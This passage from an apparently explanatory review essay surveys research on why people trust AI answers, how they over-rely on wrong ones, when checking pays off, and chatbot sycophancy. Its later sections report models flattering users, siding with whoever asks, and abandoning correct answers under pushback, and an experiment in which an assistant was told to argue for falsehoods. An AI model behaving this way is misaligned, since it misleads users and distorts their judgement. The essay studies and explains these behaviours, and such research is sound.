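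News studies usually compare an algorithm with an ordinary reporter, and the machine isn't rated more credible there either. *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* (Wang and Huang, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 30 experiments, found that people judged news slightly less credible when they thought a machine had written it. Kim, Lee and Park (2026) combined 31 studies and also found a small penalty for the AI label. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so they don't amount to 61 independent tests.

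Their findings also differ on when the label matters most. Kim and colleagues found a larger credibility penalty when a human had actually written the text, while Wang and Huang found that people's general evaluations of news suffered more when a machine had. These are different outcomes, but the conflict suggests that neither pattern is secure.

An average near zero could hide a real effect if many participants never noticed the label. Waddell checked this in July 2023 with 820 Americans, who read a story about the weather or the stock market. The byline named either "Blake Campbell, reporter" or "Automated Insights, algorithm reporter". Half the participants first saw a notice about who had written the story. At least 97% of them could later recall the author, compared with at most 53% of those who saw no notice.

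When people had seen the notice, they rated the human's story as more trustworthy than the algorithm's (5.10 versus 4.57). Without the notice, the ratings did not differ significantly. On most of the other qualities Waddell measured, including accuracy, fairness and bias, it made no significant difference whether the author was a human or an algorithm.

Waddell also tested whether an algorithm's byline makes people agree more with the rule that algorithms are objective, a step most studies take for granted. The byline did not significantly raise agreement. People who agreed more with the rule found the story only slightly more credible. On seven-point scales, each extra point of agreement went with a tenth of a point more credibility.

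Even when people hold the machine heuristic or have it brought to mind, it doesn't always lead them to favor AI. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, found that AI fact-checks brought the heuristic to mind more strongly than human ones did, yet their 480 participants thought the AI fact-checks were of lower quality. *Can professional or AI fact-checking protect trust in journalism?* (2026) reports an experiment with 526 people in which a fact-check worked no better under an AI label than under a human one, even among strong believers in the heuristic.

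There are exceptions. CU Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two large experiments in the US and the UK in which AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did. The advantage was mainly among progressives, while conservatives responded about equally to both. Waddell's review of earlier work also includes a 2019 study in which readers thought automated news was more objective but human authors were more expert. Which source such a reader trusts more will depend on whether she wants objectivity or expertise.

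Several results supporting the theory date from before ChatGPT became popular, so AI may have lost some of its reputation for objectivity once people had used it. But that can't be the whole explanation, because Waddell had already found a preference for human authors in two studies published in 2018.

The Debrief describes an experiment in which 433 people rated eight social media posts about health, with or without a label saying they were AI-generated. The label made accurate posts seem less credible and often made false ones seem more credible, so it did not help people tell them apart. Neither a general liking for machines nor a general dislike would produce that pattern. The label may have made people less sure of their first impressions, which would pull high ratings down and low ratings up.

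### When do people prefer an algorithm?

Studies of advice conflict in the same way. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over a computer program's, and algorithm appreciation is the opposite. In six experiments, Logg and two colleagues (2019) found that people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm. The tasks included estimating a number from a picture and forecasting how popular a song would be.

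Logg's paper also points out that the best-known study of algorithm aversion was about people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake, though it is often misread as evidence that people avoid algorithms in general. Appreciation before an error is compatible with aversion after one. But an error doesn't always drive people away, since CNTI's interviewees remembered chatbots getting things wrong and kept using them.

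More generally, a meta-analysis of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants suggests that people prefer AI only if they think both that it is more capable than a human at the task and that the task doesn't need a personal approach (MIT, *How we really judge AI*). If either condition fails, they prefer the human. People tend to prefer AI for forecasting a company's sales, for example, according to MIT Sloan.

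These two conditions explain the results better than a single rule about machines. They fit the Colombian students, who chose AI for facts and people for moral problems, and the UK survey in which far fewer people trusted chatbots on personal relationships than on any other topic. The woman with the question about a painkiller may prefer the chatbot if she thinks of it as looking up whether two drugs interact, or the pharmacist if she thinks the answer depends on her age, her kidneys and her other tablets.

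On average across many situations, people only slightly prefer humans to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) analysed 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average aversion to AI of about a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person rated an AI and another rated a human, the AI would get the lower rating about 56% of the time, assuming ratings follow a bell curve. Zehnle and colleagues also found that the size of the aversion depended on the domain and on what researchers called the AI, and they argue that the aversion often results from how researchers study it.

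A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean less influence. Huang and Wang's *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?* combined 121 experiments, covering 53,977 participants, and found that AI was about as persuasive as humans overall.

### A shortcut or a favourable attitude?

Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, raise a more basic problem for the theory. They showed 233 people a tweet containing an accurate or an inaccurate claim, on the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. People who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly judged the tweet and its source to be more credible, objective and accurate. But across the whole sample, ratings did not differ significantly between the human and AI profiles. Jung and colleagues call this the "evanishing effect", meaning that people recognise the label but it doesn't consistently change their ratings.

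If a rule about machines works much the same way when the source is a human journalist, the machine cue can't be what triggers it. Some people may agree with most questionnaire statements and also rate most sources highly. Or they may assume that journalists now use AI too, so the two profiles seem less different than they once did.

Jung and colleagues did find one result that fits the theory: only strong believers rated the two sources differently. But they looked at subgroups only after the main analysis showed no overall difference, and splitting 233 people into subgroups leaves few in each, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the result.

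The heuristic scale may therefore measure a favourable attitude to AI rather than a mental shortcut. Wischnewski and Krämer treat belief in the heuristic as one kind of attitude towards AI. Agreement with a statement such as "a machine's work is accurate" shows what a person thinks of machines, but not whether she used a shortcut to reach that judgement. An engineer who has tested a system for years might agree after a great deal of thought.

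In Wischnewski and Krämer's data, however, each extra point of belief went with 0.32 points more trust in the algorithm's article but only 0.10 points more in the journalist's. A general tendency to give high marks should raise both ratings equally, so it can't be the full explanation. The difference doesn't show whether people used a shortcut or had a considered liking for AI, since both would mainly raise trust in the algorithm.

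Results from other studies differ on how much attitudes matter. In the sunscreen experiment, people's prior attitudes were strongly related to their trust in the source. Ptaszek and Metzger (2026), in *Equally Credible?*, found that prior attitudes to AI had no effect on how credible people found news articles and social media posts with AI or human labels. If attitudes make no difference in such tasks, the heuristic scale must be measuring something other than attitudes when it predicts credibility. But the studies used different materials and questions, so comparing them can't show whether it does.

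Waddell accepts that agreeing with the heuristic is not the same as using it, but argues that asking people whether they used it wouldn't help, because they are unlikely to be aware of doing so. An experiment could test for the difference indirectly by giving some participants plenty of time and a reward for judging correctly, while hurrying the rest. A shortcut should affect the unhurried group's judgments less, whereas a considered opinion of AI should affect them at least as much. Even finding no drop in that group might not refute the theory, because *The MAIN Model* allows people to use the same rule while thinking carefully.

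The distinction affects how to get people to reject more wrong answers. If the woman accepts a reply because the label "AI" set off a reflex, a prompt to stop and think might be enough to make her check it. If she has concluded from experience that chatbots are reliable, she has already thought about it, and she would need evidence of how often they are wrong on questions like hers.

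## Do these beliefs predict uncritical reliance?

People who trust an AI system more accept more of its answers, both wrong and right. It is much less clear whether any particular folk theory leads them to do so. Few experiments have measured both why people believe an AI and whether they accept its wrong answers.

Thinking that chatbots are objective will lead people to believe falsehoods only if it makes them trust chatbots more, that trust makes them accept more answers, and some of those extra answers are wrong. The evidence is mixed on whether such beliefs raise trust, and fairly good that trust raises acceptance. The evidence is strong that the extra answers include wrong ones, because people are poor at telling an AI's wrong answers from its right ones.

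### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Counting how often people agree with an AI doesn't show how much they rely on it. If the woman with high blood pressure already thought the painkiller was safe, she might have taken it whatever the chatbot told her. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, deal with this by having people answer a question alone, look at the AI's advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. This gives two measures:

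- **Relative AI reliance** is how often people switch to the AI's answer, out of all the times they started wrong and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is how often people keep their own answer, out of all the times they started right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose someone starts with a wrong answer to ten questions that the AI gets right, and switches to the AI's answer on six of them. Her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she starts with the right answer to five questions that the AI gets wrong, and keeps her own answer on four, her relative self-reliance is 80%.

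The two scores need to be read together. A person who never changes her mind scores 0% and 100%, one who always takes the advice scores 100% and 0%, and one who tosses a coin scores about 50% on both. All three total about 100% without judging the advice, so only a total above 100% shows that someone can tell good advice from bad.

Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The AI gave the correct answer for half of the 16 reviews. Without explanations, people scored 29.6% for relative AI reliance and 71.9% for relative self-reliance. This means they switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% of the time when it was wrong. The researchers took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but people mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. When the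 AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the gap between the two switching rates grew from 1.5 to about 8 percentage points.

The task may have given people little basis for judgment, since they do barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews. Answering alone first, which chatbot users don't normally do, may also make people cling to their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, notes that little research has yet examined whether any of them is valid across fields.

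*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of wrong answers among those a person judged correct. This false trust rate depends on the AI as well as the person. Someone who accepts every answer has a rate of 5% with a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, and 50% with one that is right half the time.

### Do beliefs about AI raise trust?

Some evidence suggests they do. People who thought a mental health chatbot was caring rated it more trustworthy, and people who agreed with the machine heuristic put more trust in an article they thought an algorithm had written. But those ratings could partly reflect how much people liked the chatbot or AI in general. A better test is to change people's beliefs while keeping everything else the same.

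Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, ran such a test with a simulated program that finds objects in pictures. They led some participants to believe that the program was learning from their feedback, although it never changed. This belief had no significant effect on trust or on how accurate people thought the program was. However, people who had to correct its mistakes by adjusting the boxes it drew around objects trusted it less than people who only marked its answers right or wrong.

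Believing that a program learns is different from believing that it has no reason to lie, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of other folk theories. But it shows that a person can hold a theory about how a system works without trusting the system more. The experiments also cast doubt on trust based on past answers. Participants thought the picture program became less accurate over time, and participants in similar experiments with a text program thought that one became more accurate, although neither program's accuracy changed.

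Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, looked for signs that people treat AI as neutral. They asked 1,000 people to rate the accuracy of 21 political headlines from 0 to 10. One group saw no label. The others saw ChatGPT's verdict on the headline's accuracy, a political-bias label from the news-comparison service Ground News, or that bias label reversed.

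Despite the paper's title, the Ground News labels raised perceived accuracy more on average than ChatGPT's did. ChatGPT's advantage was that its labels worked about equally well across party lines, while people discounted Ground News labels when the headline went against their own politics. Hoq and colleagues suggest that people see ChatGPT as more neutral. That may be right, but ChatGPT's labels were about accuracy and Ground News's were about political leaning, so readers' politics would naturally affect their response to Ground News more. The reversed labels also raised perceived accuracy, which suggests that part of the effect comes from seeing any label at all. The study doesn't measure whether people followed ChatGPT when its verdict was wrong, so it shows that the labels influenced people but not that people over-relied on them.

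### Do people who trust an AI accept more of its answers?

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, measured people's trust in an AI as they worked through 30 problems with it. Members of the public answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms. On each problem, participants answered alone, saw the AI's answer, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

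The higher the rating, the more likely people were to switch to the AI's answer on the next problem where they disagreed with it. The correlation was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task. People gave the rating before they decided whether to switch, so the decision can't have caused the rating.

These correlations make the link look stronger than it is for individuals. Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all the decisions made at each trust level and compared the averages, which hides the differences between people who gave the same rating. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares individuals and reports a correlation of 0.43 between how much people said they would rely on an AI and how often they followed its advice, which means that stated reliance explained about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

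A trusting personality seems to matter less. Srinivasan and Thomason cite earlier studies finding that a general tendency to trust did not predict whether people relied on AI advice.

### Do they accept more wrong answers too?

In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. But they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher. Schemmer and colleagues found the same pattern, but the effects were much smaller. Trust made people slightly more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one, and slightly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI's was wrong.

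*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found the same thing with a chatbot. In the experiment, 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right about half of them. People who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Trust therefore makes people more willing to accept any answer, and whether that helps them depends on how often the AI is right.

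People could avoid this problem by noticing when an AI is unreliable and trusting it less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. In the first of four experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for, so that on the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. After each conversation, students gave a new answer and learned the correct one.

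| Assistant's record on the first four questions | Students who adopted its answer to the fifth |
|---|---|
| Always right | 95% |
| Right half the time | 80% |
| Always wrong | 61% |

Students learned from the assistant's record, but most still sided with an assistant that had been wrong on all four earlier questions. The researchers chose a fifth question that each student was unsure about, so about 40% would have switched answers by chance.

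People learned which assistants to trust only when they were told the correct answers. Without that feedback, assistants that had always been wrong persuaded them 48% of the time across the experiments, compared with 38% for assistants that had always been right. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback.

The students' trust also tended to start high, rather than build gradually from good experiences, and to fall only when they saw mistakes. In the fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

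At the end of the first experiment, students rated how likely it was that the assistant's errors were accidental, and how likely that somebody had told it to mislead them. For the assistant that was always wrong, the average ratings were 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7. These students clearly believed that an AI could mislead them, yet 61% of them had accepted its answer. As in the e-book experiment, people could suspect a motive and still find the argument convincing.

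However, Jones and colleagues told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up, and ordinary chatbots aren't given those instructions. Their result shows what can happen when a capable model argues for a falsehood, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

### How much depends on the answer itself?

People's beliefs about AI change little from one question to the next, but how readily they accept wrong answers can depend greatly on how the AI presents them. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 US adults answered eight difficult yes-or-no or either-or questions with help from an AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some of its answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither.

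| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

When people saw no sources, they agreed more with the wrong answers than with the right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. The changes in agreement therefore matter more than the levels. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, which measures of appropriate reliance should count as an improvement.

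This result is more encouraging about sources than CNTI's interviews were, but the links in this experiment were all real and mostly led to accurate pages. Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer only 37% of the time even if they opened a source, compared with 24% if they didn't.

People were also less likely to agree with Theta's wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. They agreed with 70% of these answers, compared with 83% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. One self-contradictory explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent.

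Other experiments also show that people respond to signs of quality, though not enough. According to In-Mind's *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, people estimating numbers gave ChatGPT's advice more weight than their own first guess, but gave it less weight when its explanation hinted that the advice was poor. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, not a significant difference.

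### Does knowing more about AI protect people?

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI tend to be keener on using it. Most people expect the opposite. All 36 executives surveyed at an insurance company for the research said they would aim AI products at customers who know more about AI.

In one study, 234 students took a 25-question test on AI. They then rated how much they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer predicted a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point lower for ten more correct answers. A comparison of 27 countries and several online studies found the same tendency.

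Tully and colleagues attribute the greater adoption of AI among people who know less about it to a sense of magic. These people are more likely to feel awe when AI does something that seems to need human qualities, such as writing a poem. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) notes that marketing that plays on this feeling may also lead people to overestimate AI.

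The studies measured willingness to use AI, so they don't show that ignorance makes people believe false answers. The people who knew least about AI were keen on it even though they tended to rate it as less capable and fear it more. The pattern reversed for tasks that people don't associate with human qualities, such as calculation, where those who knew more were keener on AI. Asking whether two medicines interact seems closer to a calculation than to writing a poem, so the woman who asked about a painkiller may not fit the pattern.

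Yazan and colleagues found that people with more "chatbot literacy" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But frequent users in their data had higher literacy, which seems to contradict Tully and colleagues. The results probably differ because Yazan and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with chatbots and AI, whereas Tully and colleagues tested what they knew. People who use a chatbot every day become familiar with it but don't necessarily learn how it works.

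### Other explanations for the link

Even where belief, trust and acceptance go together, the belief may not be the cause, because frequent chatbot use could produce it. In Yazan and colleagues' study, frequent users trusted chatbots more, with a correlation of 0.33. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) suggests one way use could lead to belief. People who saw an AI-written explanation accepted more answers and trusted the AI more, although they didn't trust the explanation any more than other supporting material. Perhaps they accepted the answers first and then concluded that an AI they kept agreeing with must be accurate.

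Wrong answers would build trust this way just as well as right ones, as long as nobody noticed the errors. Srinivasan and Thomason's results show that trust also affects later decisions, so the influence probably runs in both directions. Yazan and colleagues can't separate the two directions because they measured trust after people had finished the questions.

A general liking for AI could also produce both the belief and the acceptance. Someone who enjoys using chatbots may agree that they are objective and follow their advice, without either causing the other. The experiments that changed people's beliefs give this idea some support, since telling people that a program was learning didn't change their trust, and telling them that a chatbot was promoting books barely changed their choices. But liking can't explain everything. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment became less willing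 to follow a bad assistant within four questions, and their feelings about AI in general probably didn't change that fast.

Convenience is the simplest explanation for why people don't check. Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, interviewed eight graduate students who trusted their teaching assistants more than AI but used AI more. The students worried about looking foolish in front of a person, and AI was always available. One who thought AI was "terrible at math" still used it, explaining, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option". Eight interviews are too few to tell how common this is, but they show that people can rely heavily on a source they don't trust.

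Checking also takes time. Participants who opened one of Theta's sources spent about two minutes on the question, compared with one minute for those who didn't. CNTI's interviewees mostly checked when an answer surprised them or a mistake would have serious consequences, as one would expect of people trying to save effort.

Yet convenience doesn't explain why some people check much more than others when checking takes them all the same effort. Yazan and colleagues put a web search button next to the chatbot, paid a small reward for accuracy and recorded which pages people visited. Some participants checked every answer and others checked none. Their attitudes to chatbots, including how much they trusted them, were a better predictor of checking than anything about the answers. Trust may therefore do much of its harm before people evaluate an answer, by making checking seem unnecessary.

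### When is an answer worth checking?

Not checking an AI's answers can be sensible. In most of these experiments the AI was wrong about half the time, so accepting its answers unchecked was a bad policy. A good chatbot may be right far more often, in which case not checking does much less harm.

Suppose someone uses a chatbot at work. It is right 99% of the time on four-fifths of her questions and 79% of the time on the rest, which are harder, so it is right 95% of the time overall (0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 79%). She loses 60 minutes whenever she misses a wrong answer. Checking an answer takes 5 minutes and always reveals any error.

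If she never checks, she loses an average of 3 minutes per question (5% of 60). If she always checks, she loses 5 minutes. If she checks only the harder questions, she spends an average of 1 minute on checks (a fifth of 5) and loses about half a minute to errors on the easy ones (0.8 × 1% × 60). Her total is then about 1.5 minutes per question.

Checking an answer is worthwhile when the chance of an error times the loss it would cause exceeds the effort of checking. Here, the chance of error must be above 5/60, or about 8%. Error rates are well above this for the harder questions and well below it for the easy ones, but someone who used only the overall error rate of 5% would never check anything.

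The saving depends on knowing which questions are hard. If she checks a fifth of her questions at random, she does worse than if she never checks:

| What she checks | Average cost per question |
|---|---|
| Everything | 5.0 minutes |
| A random fifth | 3.4 minutes |
| Nothing | 3.0 minutes |
| A fifth, half of them harder questions | 2.7 minutes |
| Only the harder fifth | 1.5 minutes |

If she checks a fifth of her questions, checking benefits her only when more than about 37% of the ones she checks are harder questions. Many people may not manage this without help. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that people who saw ordinary AI answers did not check the wrong ones significantly more often than the right ones, although some ways of marking uncertain answers improved their choice of what to check.

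Yazan and colleagues looked for questions that chatbots get wrong and found that the difficult ones tended to have conflicting sources or several conditions to meet at once. One asked which global investment firm had committed $5 billion to a fund for India in 2025. The search results included firms that met some of the conditions, but none that met them all. Newer models may answer that question correctly, but users can still be more careful when a page could easily match only part of what they asked.

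Real checks also miss errors. A check that caught fewer than about 40% of them wouldn't be worth 5 minutes, even on the harder questions. The method of checking matters too. In Yazan and colleagues' study, consulting another AI source predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web searches did not. However, searching was an unusually poor check on those questions because the researchers had taken the wrong answer options from misleading search results.

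The harm a mistake would do matters as much as its likelihood. With the same chatbot and a check that catches every error, checking every answer takes less time overall than checking none once an error wastes more than 100 minutes. Above 500 minutes, even the easy questions are worth checking. A dangerous reaction between two medicines would be far worse for the woman with high blood pressure than losing 500 minutes, so she should ask a pharmacist even if the chatbot is right 99% of the time. But if she checked every answer about train times and recipes too, she would lose more time than someone who believed them all.

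## Why can agreement pass for objectivity?

Sycophancy, a model's unjustified tendency to agree with or flatter the user, is hard to notice for people who think machines are neutral. A sycophantic chatbot gives each user an answer close to what she already thought, so she has little reason to consider it biased. If the chatbot always favoured one political party instead, supporters of the other would notice.

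### A bias towards whoever is asking

People on the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole describe a quarrel and ask readers who was at fault. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini two versions of 1,591 of these quarrels, one from each side. With no special instructions, the model cleared the narrator of blame in both versions 24.6% of the time. When the researchers told it to put agreement first, it did so 62.7% of the time. Sometimes neither person is to blame, so clearing both narrators isn't always a mistake. But the quarrels were the same in both tests, so the increase came from the instructions.

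Even a chatbot with no opinions of its own can repeat the user's. Two flatmates who disagree could each consult such a chatbot and conclude that a neutral machine agreed with them, since neither would see the other's answer. A test of political slant that averages over many users could also miss the problem, because the chatbot doesn't consistently favor one side.

Feedback on written work shifts in the same way. When the user said she really liked a poem, an argument or a piece of mathematics, the ordinary model gave more positive feedback than it did without that remark in 94.7% of comparisons, excluding ties. When she said she really disliked the work, the model's feedback was more positive in only 2.2%.

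A user can check a false statement against a reference book, but much sycophancy isn't about facts. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) study what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image. A model can do this while disagreeing with the user. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong, and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it contradicts her and still tells her what she hoped to hear.

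### What does an agreeable chatbot do to people's judgement?

Cheng and colleagues released a preprint in October 2025 with two experiments on people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third for the version *Science* published in March 2026, bringing the total to 2,405 participants, all in the US.

In tests, 11 models available in 2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

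In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four Reddit quarrels and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told either to approve or to disapprove of what the participant had done. Afterwards, everyone rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

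| Experiment | Participants | Effect of approval on feeling in the right | Effect of approval on willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like wording | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

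People trusted the approving AI more. In the live chat, they rated its moral qualities, such as truthfulness and integrity, 9% higher. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, agreement raised perceived integrity as well as perceived ability.

These differences do not show the effect of agreement alone, because the experiments compare approval with condemnation. The disapproving version of GPT-4o had instructions to treat the participant's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

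Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, did build a neutral version, using a second pass to strip approving language from the replies. In one of their studies, 1,099 people discussed conflicts. A single conversation with the sycophantic version did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. Blaming someone else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results can be true. But some of the gap in Cheng and colleagues' experiments probably arose because the condemning AI made people think worse of themselves.

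### Do people call the agreeable chatbot objective?

Some people see an AI that agrees with them as objective. Cheng and colleagues asked people to write down their impressions of an AI after talking with it, and a few called the sycophantic version "fair" or praised its "helpful guidance free from bias". The researchers used GPT-4o to count the comments that described the AI as objective, unbiased or neutral. These made up 7% of comments about the sycophantic version and 8% of comments about the other version, not a significant difference.

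Cheng and colleagues call this a limited exploratory analysis and want further studies to check the result in a broader population. The analysis misses anyone who thought the AI was objective but didn't write it down, so it doesn't show that the other 90% or so recognized that either AI was biased. The comparison AI had instructions to disapprove of whatever the user had done, so it wasn't objective either. People therefore volunteered the word "objective" about equally often for two advisers whose verdicts were set in advance.

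The version of the paper published in *Science* includes a more direct measure. In the experiment with human and AI labels, participants rated how objective the adviser was. Agreement had a stronger effect on those who gave higher ratings, who felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. This is some of the closest evidence that agreement has more influence when people see its source as objective. However, participants were not assigned to see the adviser as objective, so those who liked the verdict may have decided afterwards that the adviser must be fair.

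In the same experiment, people trusted a reply less and rated it lower when it was labelled as written by an AI, but it changed their judgement just as much. Agreement evidently influences people even without a special reputation for machine neutrality, which counts against a purely machine-based explanation.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* found that people who discussed politics with chatbots saw sycophantic ones as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. The sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them. A user who learned to ignore compliments would therefore still be exposed to one-sided facts.

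### Why users rate an independent model lower

Naveed and Fain created four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, stay respectful, and change its position only if the user gave a good reason. A mildly sycophantic version was told to raise concerns gently, and a strongly sycophantic one was told to put agreement before accuracy. The fourth had no added instructions about its manner. The researchers tested all four on ordinary exam-style questions, then on questions where a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer.

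| Version | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct after the user pushed back |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% |
| No added instructions | 54.3% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so only comparisons within a column are valid. When the user expressed no view, the four versions were about equally accurate, so even the strongly sycophantic model had retained its knowledge. It gave wrong answers when the user expressed a view it could agree with.

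In the first of two user studies, 200 people each used one version to discuss three policies: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. The objective version scored 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. It also scored lower than the version with no added instructions on trust (3.73 versus 4.26) and satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41).

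Naveed and Fain themselves labelled the version "objective". They report ratings of respect, trust and satisfaction but not of perceived bias, so their study doesn't show that anyone mistook agreement for objectivity. It also can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the model expressed it, because the instructions changed both. People may have disliked only the tone.

The low ratings didn't correspond to worse results. In the second study, 198 people revised emails with help from one of the versions, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions. The four versions also didn't differ in how often people changed their minds about the policy questions. People lost confidence in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the version with no added instructions, although this difference was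 less certain after correcting for multiple tests. Some loss of confidence may be good on a question like the four-day week, where reasonable people disagree.

The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary model on any of these ratings. The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time in one test where 50% would be neutral, so it may have been agreeing as much as people wanted.

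### How much should agreement count?

Suppose the woman with high blood pressure is 70% sure that the painkiller is safe. She tells the chatbot so, and it agrees. How sure should she be now?

The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that the chatbot would agree with her if she were right, divided by the probability that it would agree if she were wrong. She thinks the chatbot is an independent judge that is right 80% of the time. Such a judge would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 20% if she were wrong, so the ratio is 4. She started out 70% sure, which is odds of 7 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 4 gives 28 to 3, so she should now be about 90% sure.

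But suppose the chatbot actually agrees with her 80% of the time when she is right and 70% of the time when she is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8 divided by 0.7, or about 1.14. Her odds rise only from 7 to 3 to 8 to 3, and she should be about 73% sure. Over 100 questions on which she is 70% sure, the difference looks like this:

| | Independent judge | Sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
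| Agrees when she is right (70 questions) | 56 | 56 |
| Agrees when she is wrong (30 questions) | 6 | 21 |
| All agreements | 62 | 77 |
| Share of agreements in which she is right | 90% | 73% |

The two advisers differ only on the questions she gets wrong, and she doesn't know which those are. She could notice only that the chatbot agrees with her 77 times instead of 62, which she might take as a sign that she is well informed.

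Asking more chatbots makes the mistake worse. If three agree with her and she treats each as an independent judge, she will be over 99% sure. But if all three are as sycophantic as the one in the example, she should be about 78% sure, and less if they tend to make the same errors.

Cheng and colleagues' Reddit test gives a rough upper limit on how much a model's agreement should raise someone's confidence that they are in the right in a quarrel. The models sided with 51% of the posters who were in the wrong. Even if they had sided with every poster who was in the right, agreement would have been just under twice as likely for a poster in the right as for one in the wrong. Someone who was 70% sure of being in the right could then justifiably become about 82% sure after a model agreed, assuming that Reddit's readers had judged the posters correctly.

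A sycophantic chatbot's disagreement can be much more informative than its agreement. If a chatbot agrees with 98% of a user's right beliefs and 90% of her wrong ones, its agreement should raise her confidence in a belief only from 70% to about 72%. But it objects to wrong beliefs five times as often as to right ones, so an objection should lower her confidence from 70% to about 32%. A user who wants to reject more wrong answers without losing right ones should therefore give its agreement little weight and take its objections seriously.

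### Can a chatbot mislead with true examples?

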